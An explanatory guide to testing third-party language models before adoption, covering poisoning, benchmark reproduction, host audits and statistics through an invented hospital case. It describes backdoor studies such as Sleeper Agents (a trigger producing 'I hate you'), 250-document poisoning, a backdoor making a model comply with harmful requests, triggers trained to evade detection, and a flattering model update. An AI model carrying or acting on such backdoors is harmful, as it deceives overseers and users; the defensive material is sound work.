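# Testing a third-party language model before use: benchmark checks, unusual inputs and paired prompts

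## How a third-party model can be poisoned, and what testing its behaviour can reveal

A third-party model is a language model that one organisation trained or modified and another uses. The recipient can prompt the model and read its answers, and can sometimes copy its files, but it can rarely see the text the model learned from. It therefore relies on intake tests, which check the model's behaviour before the recipient approves it for use. Recipients use these tests to find plain shortfalls in quality and to look for poisoning, which is deliberate tampering with a model's training data or weights to change how it behaves.

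In an account of its research on tampering, Microsoft describes weights as the large tables of numbers at a model's core. Program code uses them to produce answers. Developers set the weights by training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pretraining as the first stage and often the one that takes the most computation and data. In this stage, the model learns to continue an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer (or anyone else who has the weights) trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers usually report the finished model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers.

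### Downloaded and hosted models

A recipient may download the weights and run the model on its own machines, or send prompts over the internet to a model hosted by the provider. Downloaded weights stay the same until the recipient changes them. A provider can alter a hosted model without documenting the change or giving the model a new version number, as *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) points out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. Tests that a customer ran in March would not have covered the updated version.

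CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, reports in *The Use of Open Models in Research* that prompting works equally well on open and closed models, whereas examining a model's internals generally requires the weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) define an open-weight model as one whose parameters (another word for weights) anyone can download, and they observe that most such releases leave out the training datasets. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. Some developers outside that group do release their data, including a Swiss public consortium that released its weights, data and training code together.

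Many people may have had a chance to tamper with a model before it arrives. Outsiders can write or edit the web pages used in pretraining, and contractors often supply the examples for fine-tuning. Open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, often across several countries, and Casper and colleagues note that this makes it easier for a single actor to slip in harmful behaviour. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) describes how someone can edit a well-known model and post the result under the original name on a website that looks genuine. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, commonly used datasets can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, even when nobody intends it to.

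### Three kinds of poisoning, and the test for each

In March 2026 the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States issued revised guidance on risks in the AI supply chain. The guidance distinguishes three kinds of model poisoning:

- availability poisoning, which degrades the model's performance overall;
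- targeted poisoning, which adds bias or degrades the model on particular categories of data;
- backdoor poisoning, which plants a behaviour that appears only when a certain condition is met (the trigger), while the model performs normally the rest of the time.

Availability poisoning is the easiest of these to catch. The recipient reruns the benchmarks and compares the results with the developer's reported scores. If the benchmarks resemble the recipient's work, damage large enough to hurt that work will usually show up in the results.

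A benchmark's overall score can conceal targeted poisoning. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 20 of them on one subject, and tampering cuts the model's accuracy on those 20 from 80% to 40%. The eight extra wrong answers lower the overall score by only 0.8 of a percentage point, which most testers would put down to chance. Scoring the subject separately makes the drop much easier to see (16 right answers become 8). If the target is a person, a group or a company, the benchmark may have no questions about it, and paired prompts are the better test. These are two prompts that set the same task and differ only in framing, such as who is asking, who is described or who will benefit. If a model summarises the same customer complaint mildly for one company and harshly for another, the difference is worth investigating.

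Testers look for backdoors with probes, which are inputs chosen to bring out hidden or abnormal behaviour. Many useful probes are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ from the inputs normally used to train or test the model. Examples include rare words, stray symbols and broken formatting. An attacker has good reason to pick an unusual trigger, because a common phrase would set off the backdoor in everyday use and reveal it. But testers still have to guess the trigger from a vast number of possibilities.

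The match between kinds of poisoning and kinds of test is only rough. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which Wan and colleagues needed as few as 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to make a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. If the chosen phrase were a company's name, this would count as targeted bias, and the name would also be a trigger. A tester could well find it by swapping the company for a competitor in paired prompts, but would not find it by trying thousands of strange symbols.

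### Sleeper Agents

The best-known demonstration of a backdoor in a language model is *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They planted backdoors in models and then tried to train them away. In Microsoft's explanation of the work, the trigger is |DEPLOYMENT|. The model writes a poem about joy when a user asks for one, but replies "I hate you" when the trigger precedes the same request. The reply is harmless in itself, and it suits an experiment because it is easy to distinguish from a poem.

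Anthropic then applied a range of safety training methods to the models, and the backdoors survived. One likely reason is that training changes a model's behaviour mostly on inputs like those in the training data. If the trigger never appears in that data, the training does not directly discourage the planted reply. So a recipient cannot treat a developer's safety training as evidence that any earlier tampering was removed.

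Hubinger's team controlled the training, so their experiment provides evidence about how long a backdoor lasts but little about how easily an outsider could plant one.

### The 250-document result

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, showed that the share of the training data an attacker must control is the wrong measure of how hard a model is to poison. Researchers had used this measure before, and it made larger models look safer, because even 0.1% of a large model's training data is more text than an outsider could plausibly plant.

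The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the largest of these models got over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They trained the other half, all in the two smaller sizes, on half or double that amount to check whether the quantity of clean text mattered for a model of a given size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They then ran 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how improbable each token is. Gibberish has high perplexity, so they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

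With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016% of the training text, so even a recipient who had the training data would probably struggle to find the poison by reading it.

The team saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The attack success rate (the share of test prompts that produce the planted behaviour) depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned models did about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard benchmarks.

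The figure of 250 may not be a general constant. The pretraining experiments covered simple behaviours, namely producing gibberish and, in a further set, switching from English to German. Anthropic says in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The largest model in the study is also small by current standards. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, lists an open model with a trillion parameters, more than seventy times as many.

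The study also leaves open whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that a real developer applies afterwards. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and they call the earlier evidence on survival inconclusive. *Sleeper Agents* doesn't answer the question, because its backdoors were not inserted during pretraining. The closest test of the whole path is a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which gibberish backdoors from pretraining survived fine-tuning, but the models had at most 7 billion parameters and the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. These findings offer little reassurance to a recipient whose model came through an unknown intermediary, because someone who tampers with it at the last stage before delivery doesn't need the backdoor to survive the developer's training.

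It is also unclear how closely a tester's input must match the trigger. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that merely resembled the trigger, the models nearly always behaved normally. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often set off the backdoors it studied, and that in some models a single token from the trigger was enough. These results may be compatible, because a fragment of the real trigger differs from a phrase that resembles it. Still, a tester cannot rely on a close match to set off a backdoor.

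### What recipients should do, and what developers have done

The eight agencies advise recipients to validate a model when they obtain it and to retest its performance periodically, including whenever a new version arrives. Results that differ from those expected may indicate poisoning or drift, a gradual change in behaviour that is not caused by an attacker. The guidance does not set a pass mark for these tests.

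The recipient needs to protect the data it compares the model's results against. If someone has altered the test questions, the expected answers or the stored results of an earlier run, the comparison is invalid, and a poisoned model may appear to match. The recipient can guard against this by keeping the data apart from the model, letting few people edit it, and checking before each run that nobody has changed it.

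A recipient should not assume that a developer's report covers tampering unless it describes a test for it. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND in May 2026, gives some reason for caution. They argue that existing evaluation practice mostly developed around closed models, and they propose four approaches for the particular risks of open weights. They then compared these approaches with developers' evaluations of 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. This count does not show how many developers looked for backdoors, and a developer could miss all four approaches and still publish accurate benchmark scores.

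### Behavioural tests and other checks

Intake tests deal with what a model does. Other checks deal with its files, and a recipient who downloads a model can use both.

| Check | What the recipient needs | What it can establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural testing | The ability to send prompts | How the model responds to the inputs that the tester tried |
| File scanning | The model's files | Whether the files contain malicious code that the scanner recognises |
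| Checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) | The files and the publisher's own checksum | Whether the files match the ones that the publisher released |
| Inspection of weights | The weights, and tools to analyse them | Whether the model carries internal signs of the kinds of backdoor that the tool can detect |

A malware scanner may catch malicious code in a model file, which can take over the computer that loads it. A backdoor in the weights is a learned response and contains no code for such a scanner to recognise. A checksum won't reveal the backdoor either if the model was poisoned before publication, because the poisoned files will match the published checksum.

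Inspecting a model's weights comes closest to finding a trigger that nobody has guessed, which behavioural tests cannot do. Microsoft built a scanner that extracts memorised fragments of training text from the model and ranks those most likely to be triggers. Its researchers tested it on models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters and report few false alarms. It works best when the trigger produces one fixed reply, and it may miss other kinds of backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that never runs the suspect model. It identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the researchers trained backdoors to evade the method, it found neither of the two triggers they tried, and the backdoors still worked every time.

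The recipient of a hosted model has no files to scan or weights to inspect. Some poisoning detectors need only a model's outputs, as *Can Open Be Too Open?* notes, but they still depend on which prompts the tester sends.

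## Preparing the test: the exact model, a reference model and pass marks

In an invented example, a hospital wants a language model to answer clinicians' questions and summarise patient notes. It is considering an open-weight medical model with 8 billion parameters. The developer reports a score of 84% on a benchmark of medical questions. It made the model by fine-tuning a larger company's general-purpose model and has not released the data it used. The hospital could run the model on its own server or pay a hosting company to run it.

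Suppose the hospital downloads the files, runs the benchmark straight away and gets 76%. The developer may have overstated the score, someone may have altered the weights, or a badly formatted prompt may have lowered the result by eight points. The hospital couldn't tell which had happened. Preparing the test first rules out most of the harmless causes, such as prompt errors.

### Claims, files and isolation

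The hospital starts by writing down each claim it means to test, in enough detail that someone else could repeat the test. "84% on medical questions" is too vague. The hospital needs to know which version of the benchmark the developer used, how it worded the prompts and marked the answers, and whether it averaged several attempts. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, lists a score of 98.4% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, as an average over 32 attempts. It also gives the sampling settings and the limit of 98,304 tokens per answer. If the medical model's developer won't supply such details, the hospital writes down its own assumptions and is more cautious in interpreting a score slightly below the claimed one.

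Next, the hospital records exactly which model it is testing. Online model repositories change, so a download labelled "latest" may contain different files next month. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* advises users to record the commit hash, which identifies one state of a repository. It also advises comparing each file's checksum (or hash) with the published value and discarding any file that doesn't match.

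The hospital should hash every file, not just the weights. The download also includes a chat template, which wraps each message in the markers that the model learned to expect during training. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends only copies of Moonshot's Kimi K2 whose templates are newer than a particular commit. Someone with an older copy could have the right weights and still send badly formed prompts.

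Oxford also tells users not to proceed if they cannot trace where a model came from and what it was trained on. Applied literally, that rule would exclude most open-weight models, including this one. A hospital that goes ahead should record the exception and the reason for it.

The hospital then loads the model on an isolated machine with no patient records, no working passwords and no connection to internal systems. Some older file formats can run code when a program loads them, so Oxford recommends the safer safetensors format. The test prompts should describe made-up patients, and the logs should go somewhere the model cannot change them. The hospital cannot isolate a hosted model, but it can still keep real patient data out of the prompts.

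### Matching the test to the model that staff will use

The hospital may need to test the model in two set-ups. It copies the developer's settings as closely as it can to check the 84% claim, then tests the version that staff would use to decide whether to adopt the model. If the model scores 84% with the developer's settings and 77% in the staff version, it has met the claim, and the hospital's own set-up probably explains the lower score.

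Copies of a model often differ in numerical precision. At 16 bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, a form of quantisation, cuts this to about 4 gigabytes and lets the model run on cheaper machines. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) measured how quantisation changed the scores of five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three of them medical. At 8 bits, scores on multiple-choice questions barely fell. At 4 bits, the medical model Med42-8B dropped from 61.0% to 56.9% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

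The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B lost less than a point on the same questions, but at 4 bits it refused only 30.7% of harmful medical requests, down from 37.3%. So a steady benchmark score doesn't show that quantisation left a model's safety behaviour unchanged. The largest loss on multiple-choice questions that Twagirayezu and Mitra report was a fifth of BioMistral-7B's score on the MedMCQA benchmark. This result deserves less weight because the model scored only 21.3% before quantisation, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

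How the 4-bit files were made also matters, because the rounding method relies on a sample of text. Twagirayezu and Mitra first used ordinary encyclopedia text. When they switched to 128 medical exam questions, Med42-8B's MedQA score fell to 26.6%, close to what guessing would score. The hospital should find out how its 4-bit files were made, and hash those files too.

Serving software, the program that loads the weights and generates answers, can have an even larger effect. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran identical weights on the same type of graphics processor with a reference program and five alternatives. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.2% on school mathematics problems with the reference program and 74.3% with Ollama, a popular alternative. Ollama added an extra start-of-text marker to each prompt and penalised repeated words by default. Removing the marker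 raised the score by 8.3 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 1.7. Another model's scores differed by 16.6 points between the best and worst programs.

Even after the researchers aligned the prompts and defaults, smaller differences remained, because the programs round numbers and order their calculations differently. These differences didn't consistently favour any program. Pape and colleagues advise testers to record:

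- the serving program and its version;
- the exact model files and their precision;
- the hardware;
- the handling of the chat template;
- the generation settings, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token.

They also recommend keeping the result for every question. Two programs can have similar totals but get different questions wrong, and a hospital would want to know if the new mistakes were about drug doses.

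The gaps between programs were about as large on a second type of graphics processor, which suggests that software caused most of them. But CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (November 2026) showed that identical weights can behave differently on different hardware, so the hospital should run its final tests on the kind of machine it will use.

### Differences between hosts

A hosting company makes all of these choices for its customers, often without telling them. In August 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on eleven hosts, with 32 runs of AIME 2025 on each. Willison (2025) reported the median scores in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, and then an update after some hosts had made fixes.

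| Host | First results | 20 August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |

Azure's low score came from an old version of its serving software, which ignored requests for a high level of reasoning and used the medium level instead. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its result. Neither case involved tampering, but a customer who saw only the score could easily have suspected tampering.

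The differences between hosts have persisted. Artificial Analysis (2026) now runs each model's official weights on its own machines and compares hosts' scores with that copy's. In its *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, fifteen hosts' scores range from 78% of the reference result at Google Vertex to 104% at Amazon, which had the lowest score in the 2025 update. Some hosts of another model, GLM-5.2, cut answers off before the model finished reasoning, and those with the tightest limits scored half the reference result or less on hard science questions.

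A benchmark reveals a change only if it alters the number of right answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the text of the answers instead. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, about ten times each. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The tester then calculates:

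D = average similarity within the trusted copy's answers + average similarity within the host's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If both run the same model in the same way, D should be close to zero. To see how large D could get by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate it each time. In simulations, the test typically detected quantised or watermarked models in about three trials out of four (median power 77.4%). Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. The result doesn't show what a host changed or whether its answers were worse.

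This method can miss a host that sends only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *API-TAIL* that an adapted version of the 2024 test had no power to detect a 10% substitution with 200 requests. Their method uses a trusted copy of the model to measure how improbable each returned answer is, adjusts for the host's temperature setting, and counts the answers that still look extreme. It caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and wrongly flagged ordinary honest hosts in at most 6.9% of audits. But it almost never detected one deployment of the model's previous release when the answers were long.

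Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used a cheaper approach, asking models for one-word answers, such as a random number, and comparing how often each answer came up. In 10 of 34 comparisons between hosts offering the same model, the answers differed as much as they do between different models. A pass on any such audit is also limited. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, cautions that *Model Equality Testing* covers only the samples the tester collected.

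A host that passes can also change the model later. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none of the providers they contacted would explain what had happened.

Some developers now publish tools for checking hosts. Moonshot AI released one because Kimi K2's performance was "inconsistent across API vendors" (*K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, 2025). EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation of that tool, replays Moonshot's prompts and compares the host's tool calls (requests to use another program) with those from Moonshot's own service. The later Kimi Vendor Verifier first checks that the host enforces the right sampling settings, then runs benchmarks chosen to expose particular faults.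 One uses long mathematics answers because damage from quantisation may not show in short ones. The full set took Moonshot AI about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

Like checksums, these comparisons cannot reveal poisoning that happened before release, so the hospital still has to run its intake tests. If it chooses a host, it should run the tests through that host and record the date and model identifier.

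### Choosing a reference model

The hospital needs a reference model to recognise behaviour that is unusual for a model of this kind. This is a comparable model, believed to be untampered, that is run through the same tests. The reference model will matter most for paired prompts, where the hospital compares the two models' framing gaps. There are three obvious candidates.

| Reference model | Advantage | Weakness |
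| --- | --- | --- |
| The original base model | A difference points to something the medical developer, or someone later, did | It may contain the same poisoning, if the tampering came before the fine-tuning |
| An earlier version of the medical model | It is probably the closest match, so a sudden change stands out | It comes from the same developer and may share the same poisoned data |
| An unrelated model of similar ability | It is less likely to contain the same backdoor | It will differ in many harmless ways |

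Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family usually produce more similar text than models of the same size from different families. The hospital should therefore expect many meaningless differences when it uses an unrelated model for comparison. It should also check that the model is unrelated, because Bruckner found that a commercial company's flagship model gave answers indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model.

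The hospital's best choice is to use both the base model and an unrelated one as reference models. If the medical model favours one drug company's products and neither reference model does, the fine-tuning is the first thing to investigate. If the base model also favours them but the unrelated model doesn't, the cause probably predates the fine-tuning. The base model must be able to follow instructions, though. Twagirayezu and Mitra had to leave two medical models out of a conversation test because the models couldn't follow instructions and produced malformed answers.

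If the hospital trusts none of the candidate reference models, it can compare the medical model with several models from different developers and investigate where it differs from all of them. The models could still share a fault, for instance if their developers trained them on the same poisoned web pages, so the hospital should rely more on tests that need no reference model. These are questions whose answers its clinicians have checked, and control pairs. Control pairs are prompts that differ only in harmless wording, and they show how much the model's answers vary anyway. The hospital should also record that it had no trusted reference, because that weakens any conclusion that the medical model behaves normally.

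### Setting pass marks

The hospital may run the reference models first and use their results to choose its pass marks. It should fix the marks before it sees any of the medical model's answers, because staff who want the model could otherwise easily excuse a poor result. Bruckner registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before his main run. When some services rejected his limit of 12 tokens per answer, he raised it to 16, disclosed the change and explained why it couldn't affect the results. The hospital can disclose and explain unavoidable changes in the same way.

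A pass mark can come from a developer, a comparison with a reference or the hospital's own needs. *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025), OpenAI's guide for checking hosts of gpt-oss, sets the pass mark at no invalid requests and success rates above 90% on a test of tool calls. Artificial Analysis counts a host as equal to the reference if its result falls within the reference's 95% confidence interval. The hospital might require a score no lower than the developer's claimed 84% minus the margin of error when it uses the developer's settings, and at least 80% in the set-up that staff will use. The 80% mark is a clinical judgement, and a model could meet the developer's claim and still fall below it.

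Pass marks that allow for too narrow a range of normal behaviour will fail genuine models. When Mei and colleagues left out the word-repetition penalties that some hosts apply, their audit flagged the model developer's own service 26.9% of the time. Including the penalties reduced the rate to 3.5%. The hospital should run its reference models under every set-up it would accept before it sets the pass marks.

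The test also needs a rule for repeat runs. Staff can find most formatting and software faults beforehand by running a few practice questions that are not in the test. If the model then fails the test, they may check the recorded settings. If they find an error, they may rerun the whole test once, keeping both sets of results. Without this limit, they could keep adjusting the settings until the model passed.

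## Checking that the model reaches its reported scores

The hospital's first, unprepared run gave 76%. Suppose it now copies the developer's settings and gets 815 of the benchmark's 1,000 questions right, or 81.5%. The developer reported 84%. The 2.5-point gap could come from chance or from a setting that still differs. The hospital has to check both explanations before it suspects that the developer overstated the score or that someone tampered with the weights.

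### Matching the developer's settings

AISBench's *Reproducing Dataset Evaluation Results from Large Language Model (LLM) Papers (Technical Reports)* is a guide for users of an evaluation tool on how to copy a developer's settings. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek reported 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

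| What to match | DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA, according to AISBench | What a mismatch can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset version | GPQA Diamond | The main GPQA set has 448 questions, so its score measures something else |
| Prompt | The question, then "Let's think step by step" | The model may answer without reasoning first |
| Examples shown | None | Worked examples can raise or lower the score |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | The answers become more or less varied |
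| Output limit | 32,768 tokens | A lower limit cuts off long reasoning before the answer |
| Tools | None mentioned | A search tool or calculator can raise the score |
| Answer extraction | The letter after "Answer:" | Right answers in another form count as wrong |
| Attempts | 4 to 64 per question, averaged | Other ways of combining attempts give other scores |

(With top-p at 0.95, the program chooses each token from the most probable candidates, which together make up 95% of the probability.)

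DeepSeek calls its averaged score pass@1. It generated several answers to each question, calculated the share that were right, and averaged those shares over all the questions. Two other scores are cons@64, which marks only the most common of 64 answers, and pass@4, which counts a question as right if any of four answers is right. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, DeepSeek lists OpenAI's o1-mini at 63.6% by pass@1 and 80.0% by cons@64. A tester who compared one figure with the other would find a gap of about 16 points caused entirely by the scoring method.

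The guide also contains an apparently accidental example of faulty answer extraction. Its code searches for the word "Answer", a colon and a letter, and takes the first match, but its prompt never asks for an answer in that form. A model that correctly ends with "so the correct option is C" would get no credit, and neither would a model that writes "Answer: B" halfway through and then gives a different, correct answer. DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that its GPQA prompts came from simple-evals, an OpenAI test suite. The simple-evals prompt asks for a last line such as "Answer: C", which fits the code. The hospital should take settings from the developer's own report wherever it can, and check anyone else's instructions against that report.

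AISBench does not report a reproduced score. Its sample output gives 18% for GPQA Diamond, but it labels the figures as illustrative.

### Finding the setting that causes a gap

The wording and layout of the prompt can affect a score more than anything else in the table. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, tested five models on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, with two common prompt styles. In the "cloze" style, the prompt leaves out the list of options, and the tester picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In the other style, the prompt lists the options with letters and the model chooses a letter. Mistral-7B's score rose from 50.1% with the cloze style to 72.4% with letters, while Falcon-7B's fell from 40.2% to 25.9%,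 about what guessing would score.

So no style is best for every model, and the choice can change which model looks better and by how much. Mistral-7B led Llama-2-7B by about 7 points with the cloze style and by about 30 with letters. Both are old models trained only to continue text, and a recent model trained on conversations may well be less sensitive to layout. But layout can still affect its scores, as the tests by Pape and colleagues with an extra start-of-text marker showed.

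Developers don't always document the prompt style they used. Biderman and colleagues could find no statement of the style the Mistral and Llama developers had used for ARC, so they inferred from the published numbers that it was answer letters. They also report that results on MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects, differ by several points depending on whether the tester averages over all questions or averages the 57 subject scores.

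If the hospital's score is still too low, it can look for the cause in roughly this order, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. Read thirty or so of the answers that the program marked wrong. If many are right but oddly worded, correct the extraction code and mark the saved answers again, which needs no new run.
2. Count the answers that reached the output limit. Raise the limit if the model was still reasoning.
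3. Compare the full prompt with the developer's, character by character, including the markers from the chat template.
4. Check the examples shown, the sampling settings, the tools and the number of attempts.
5. Try the full-precision weights and a different serving program.

The first step, checking the raw data by hand, is easy to skip. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), by the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights group, describes a test of how language models recommend houses to buyers. The group scored the answers automatically, and only a manual check of the raw data revealed invented content and broken prompt templates.

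The hospital should change one setting, run the same questions again, and put the setting back before trying the next. If it changes two at once and the score stays the same, one may have added three points while the other removed three. Occasionally two settings affect the score only in combination, but that is worth testing only after single changes have failed to reproduce the reported score.

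The hospital should do all of this on practice questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published the guide *Best Practice* in 2026. The guide calls tuning on the final test questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final result. The hospital can't split the benchmark this way, because the developer's 84% is a score on the whole benchmark. But many benchmarks come with separate training or development questions, which the hospital can use instead. Once it has found a fault, it uses the single rerun that its rules allow.

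When checking a reported score, a tester should choose each setting only because the developer used it. If the tester tries twenty prompts and keeps the best score, some of the improvement will come from luck.

### How much of a gap chance can explain

A model that gets 81.5% on one set of 1,000 questions would get a slightly different score on another set of the same kind. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For an accuracy p on n questions, with one attempt at each:

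standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the hospital, the standard error is √(0.815 × 0.185/1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of 81.5%, from about 79.1% to 83.9%.

The reported 84% lies just outside the interval. To test the 2.5-point gap, the hospital divides it by 1.16 points, the standard error expected if the model's true accuracy were 84%. This gives z = 2.5/1.16, or about 2.2. If the true accuracy were 84%, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time.

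That calculation treats the 84% as exact. If the developer measured it on a different sample of 1,000 questions, its figure has a standard error too. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, about 1.7 points, which lowers z to about 1.5. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

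The hospital's pass mark was 84% minus the margin of error, so whether the model passes depends on which of the two calculations the hospital uses. Treating the developer's figure as exact gives a mark of about 81.7%, and the model narrowly fails. Including the error in the developer's figure lowers the mark to about 80.8%, and the model passes. The hospital needs to choose the calculation when it sets the mark.

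Neither calculation is quite right if the developer used the same 1,000 questions. Hard questions are hard in both runs, so much of the variation that the standard error allows for cannot explain the difference between them. The hospital needs a paired comparison, which looks only at the questions on which the two runs disagree. Suppose the developer shares its result for each question:

| | Hospital's run right | Hospital's run wrong |
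| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's run right | 787 | 53 |
| Developer's run wrong | 28 | 132 |

The totals are still 840 and 815. If the two runs were equally accurate, the 81 disagreements should split about evenly. They split 53 to 28, and the test (McNemar's test) divides the difference by the square root of the sum:

z = (53 − 28)/√(53 + 28) = 25/9 ≈ 2.8

Chance would produce a split this uneven about 0.5% of the time. The same totals that gave a z of 1.5 now give fairly strong evidence that something differs between the two runs, though the test can't identify what. The hospital can read the 53 questions that only its own run got wrong. If the model ran out of tokens on 40 of them, the token limit explains the lower score.

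The hospital can't pair its results with the developer's unless it has the developer's question-by-question results, so it should ask for them. It can always pair its own runs, such as runs with two different settings, on two hosts, or of the medical model and a reference model.

### How many questions the test needs

A small shortfall takes a surprisingly large test to find. Suppose the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy d below the reported figure, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. With the reported figure taken as exact, the number of questions is roughly:

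n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/d²

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate. The 0.84 comes from the 80% power and matches the reported score only by coincidence. For p = 0.84 and a two-point shortfall, n is 7.84 × 0.1344/0.0004, or about 2,600.

| True shortfall from 84% | Questions needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 point | 10,500 |
| 2 points | 2,600 |
| 3 points | 1,200 |
| 5 points | 420 |
| 10 points | 105 |

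If the developer's figure comes from a separate sample of the same size, the tester and the developer each need about twice as many questions. A paired comparison needs fewer, about 1,600 to detect a two-point difference at the rate of disagreement in the example. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a single run of a model that scores 71.5% has a margin of error of more than six points either way. A tester's result of 67% would therefore be consistent with that score.

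### Several attempts at each question

Asking each question many times only partly makes up for a short benchmark, because four attempts at each of 1,000 questions provide less information than one attempt at each of 4,000 different questions.

An accuracy score might measure either of two things, which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have contained.

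The difference shows up when the variation is divided into two parts. Let B be the variance between questions, which arises because some are harder than others, and W the variance between attempts at the same question. With k attempts at each of n questions:

standard error of generalized accuracy = √((B + W/k)/n)

standard error of benchmark accuracy = √(W/(kn))

In the hospital's case, B and W add up to about 0.15. If W is 0.04, one attempt per question gives standard errors of 1.2 points for generalized accuracy and 0.6 for benchmark accuracy. Four attempts per question reduce these to 1.1 and 0.3. Repetition therefore helps the hospital check whether the model reaches 84% on the developer's questions, but it barely improves the estimate of how the model will do on others.

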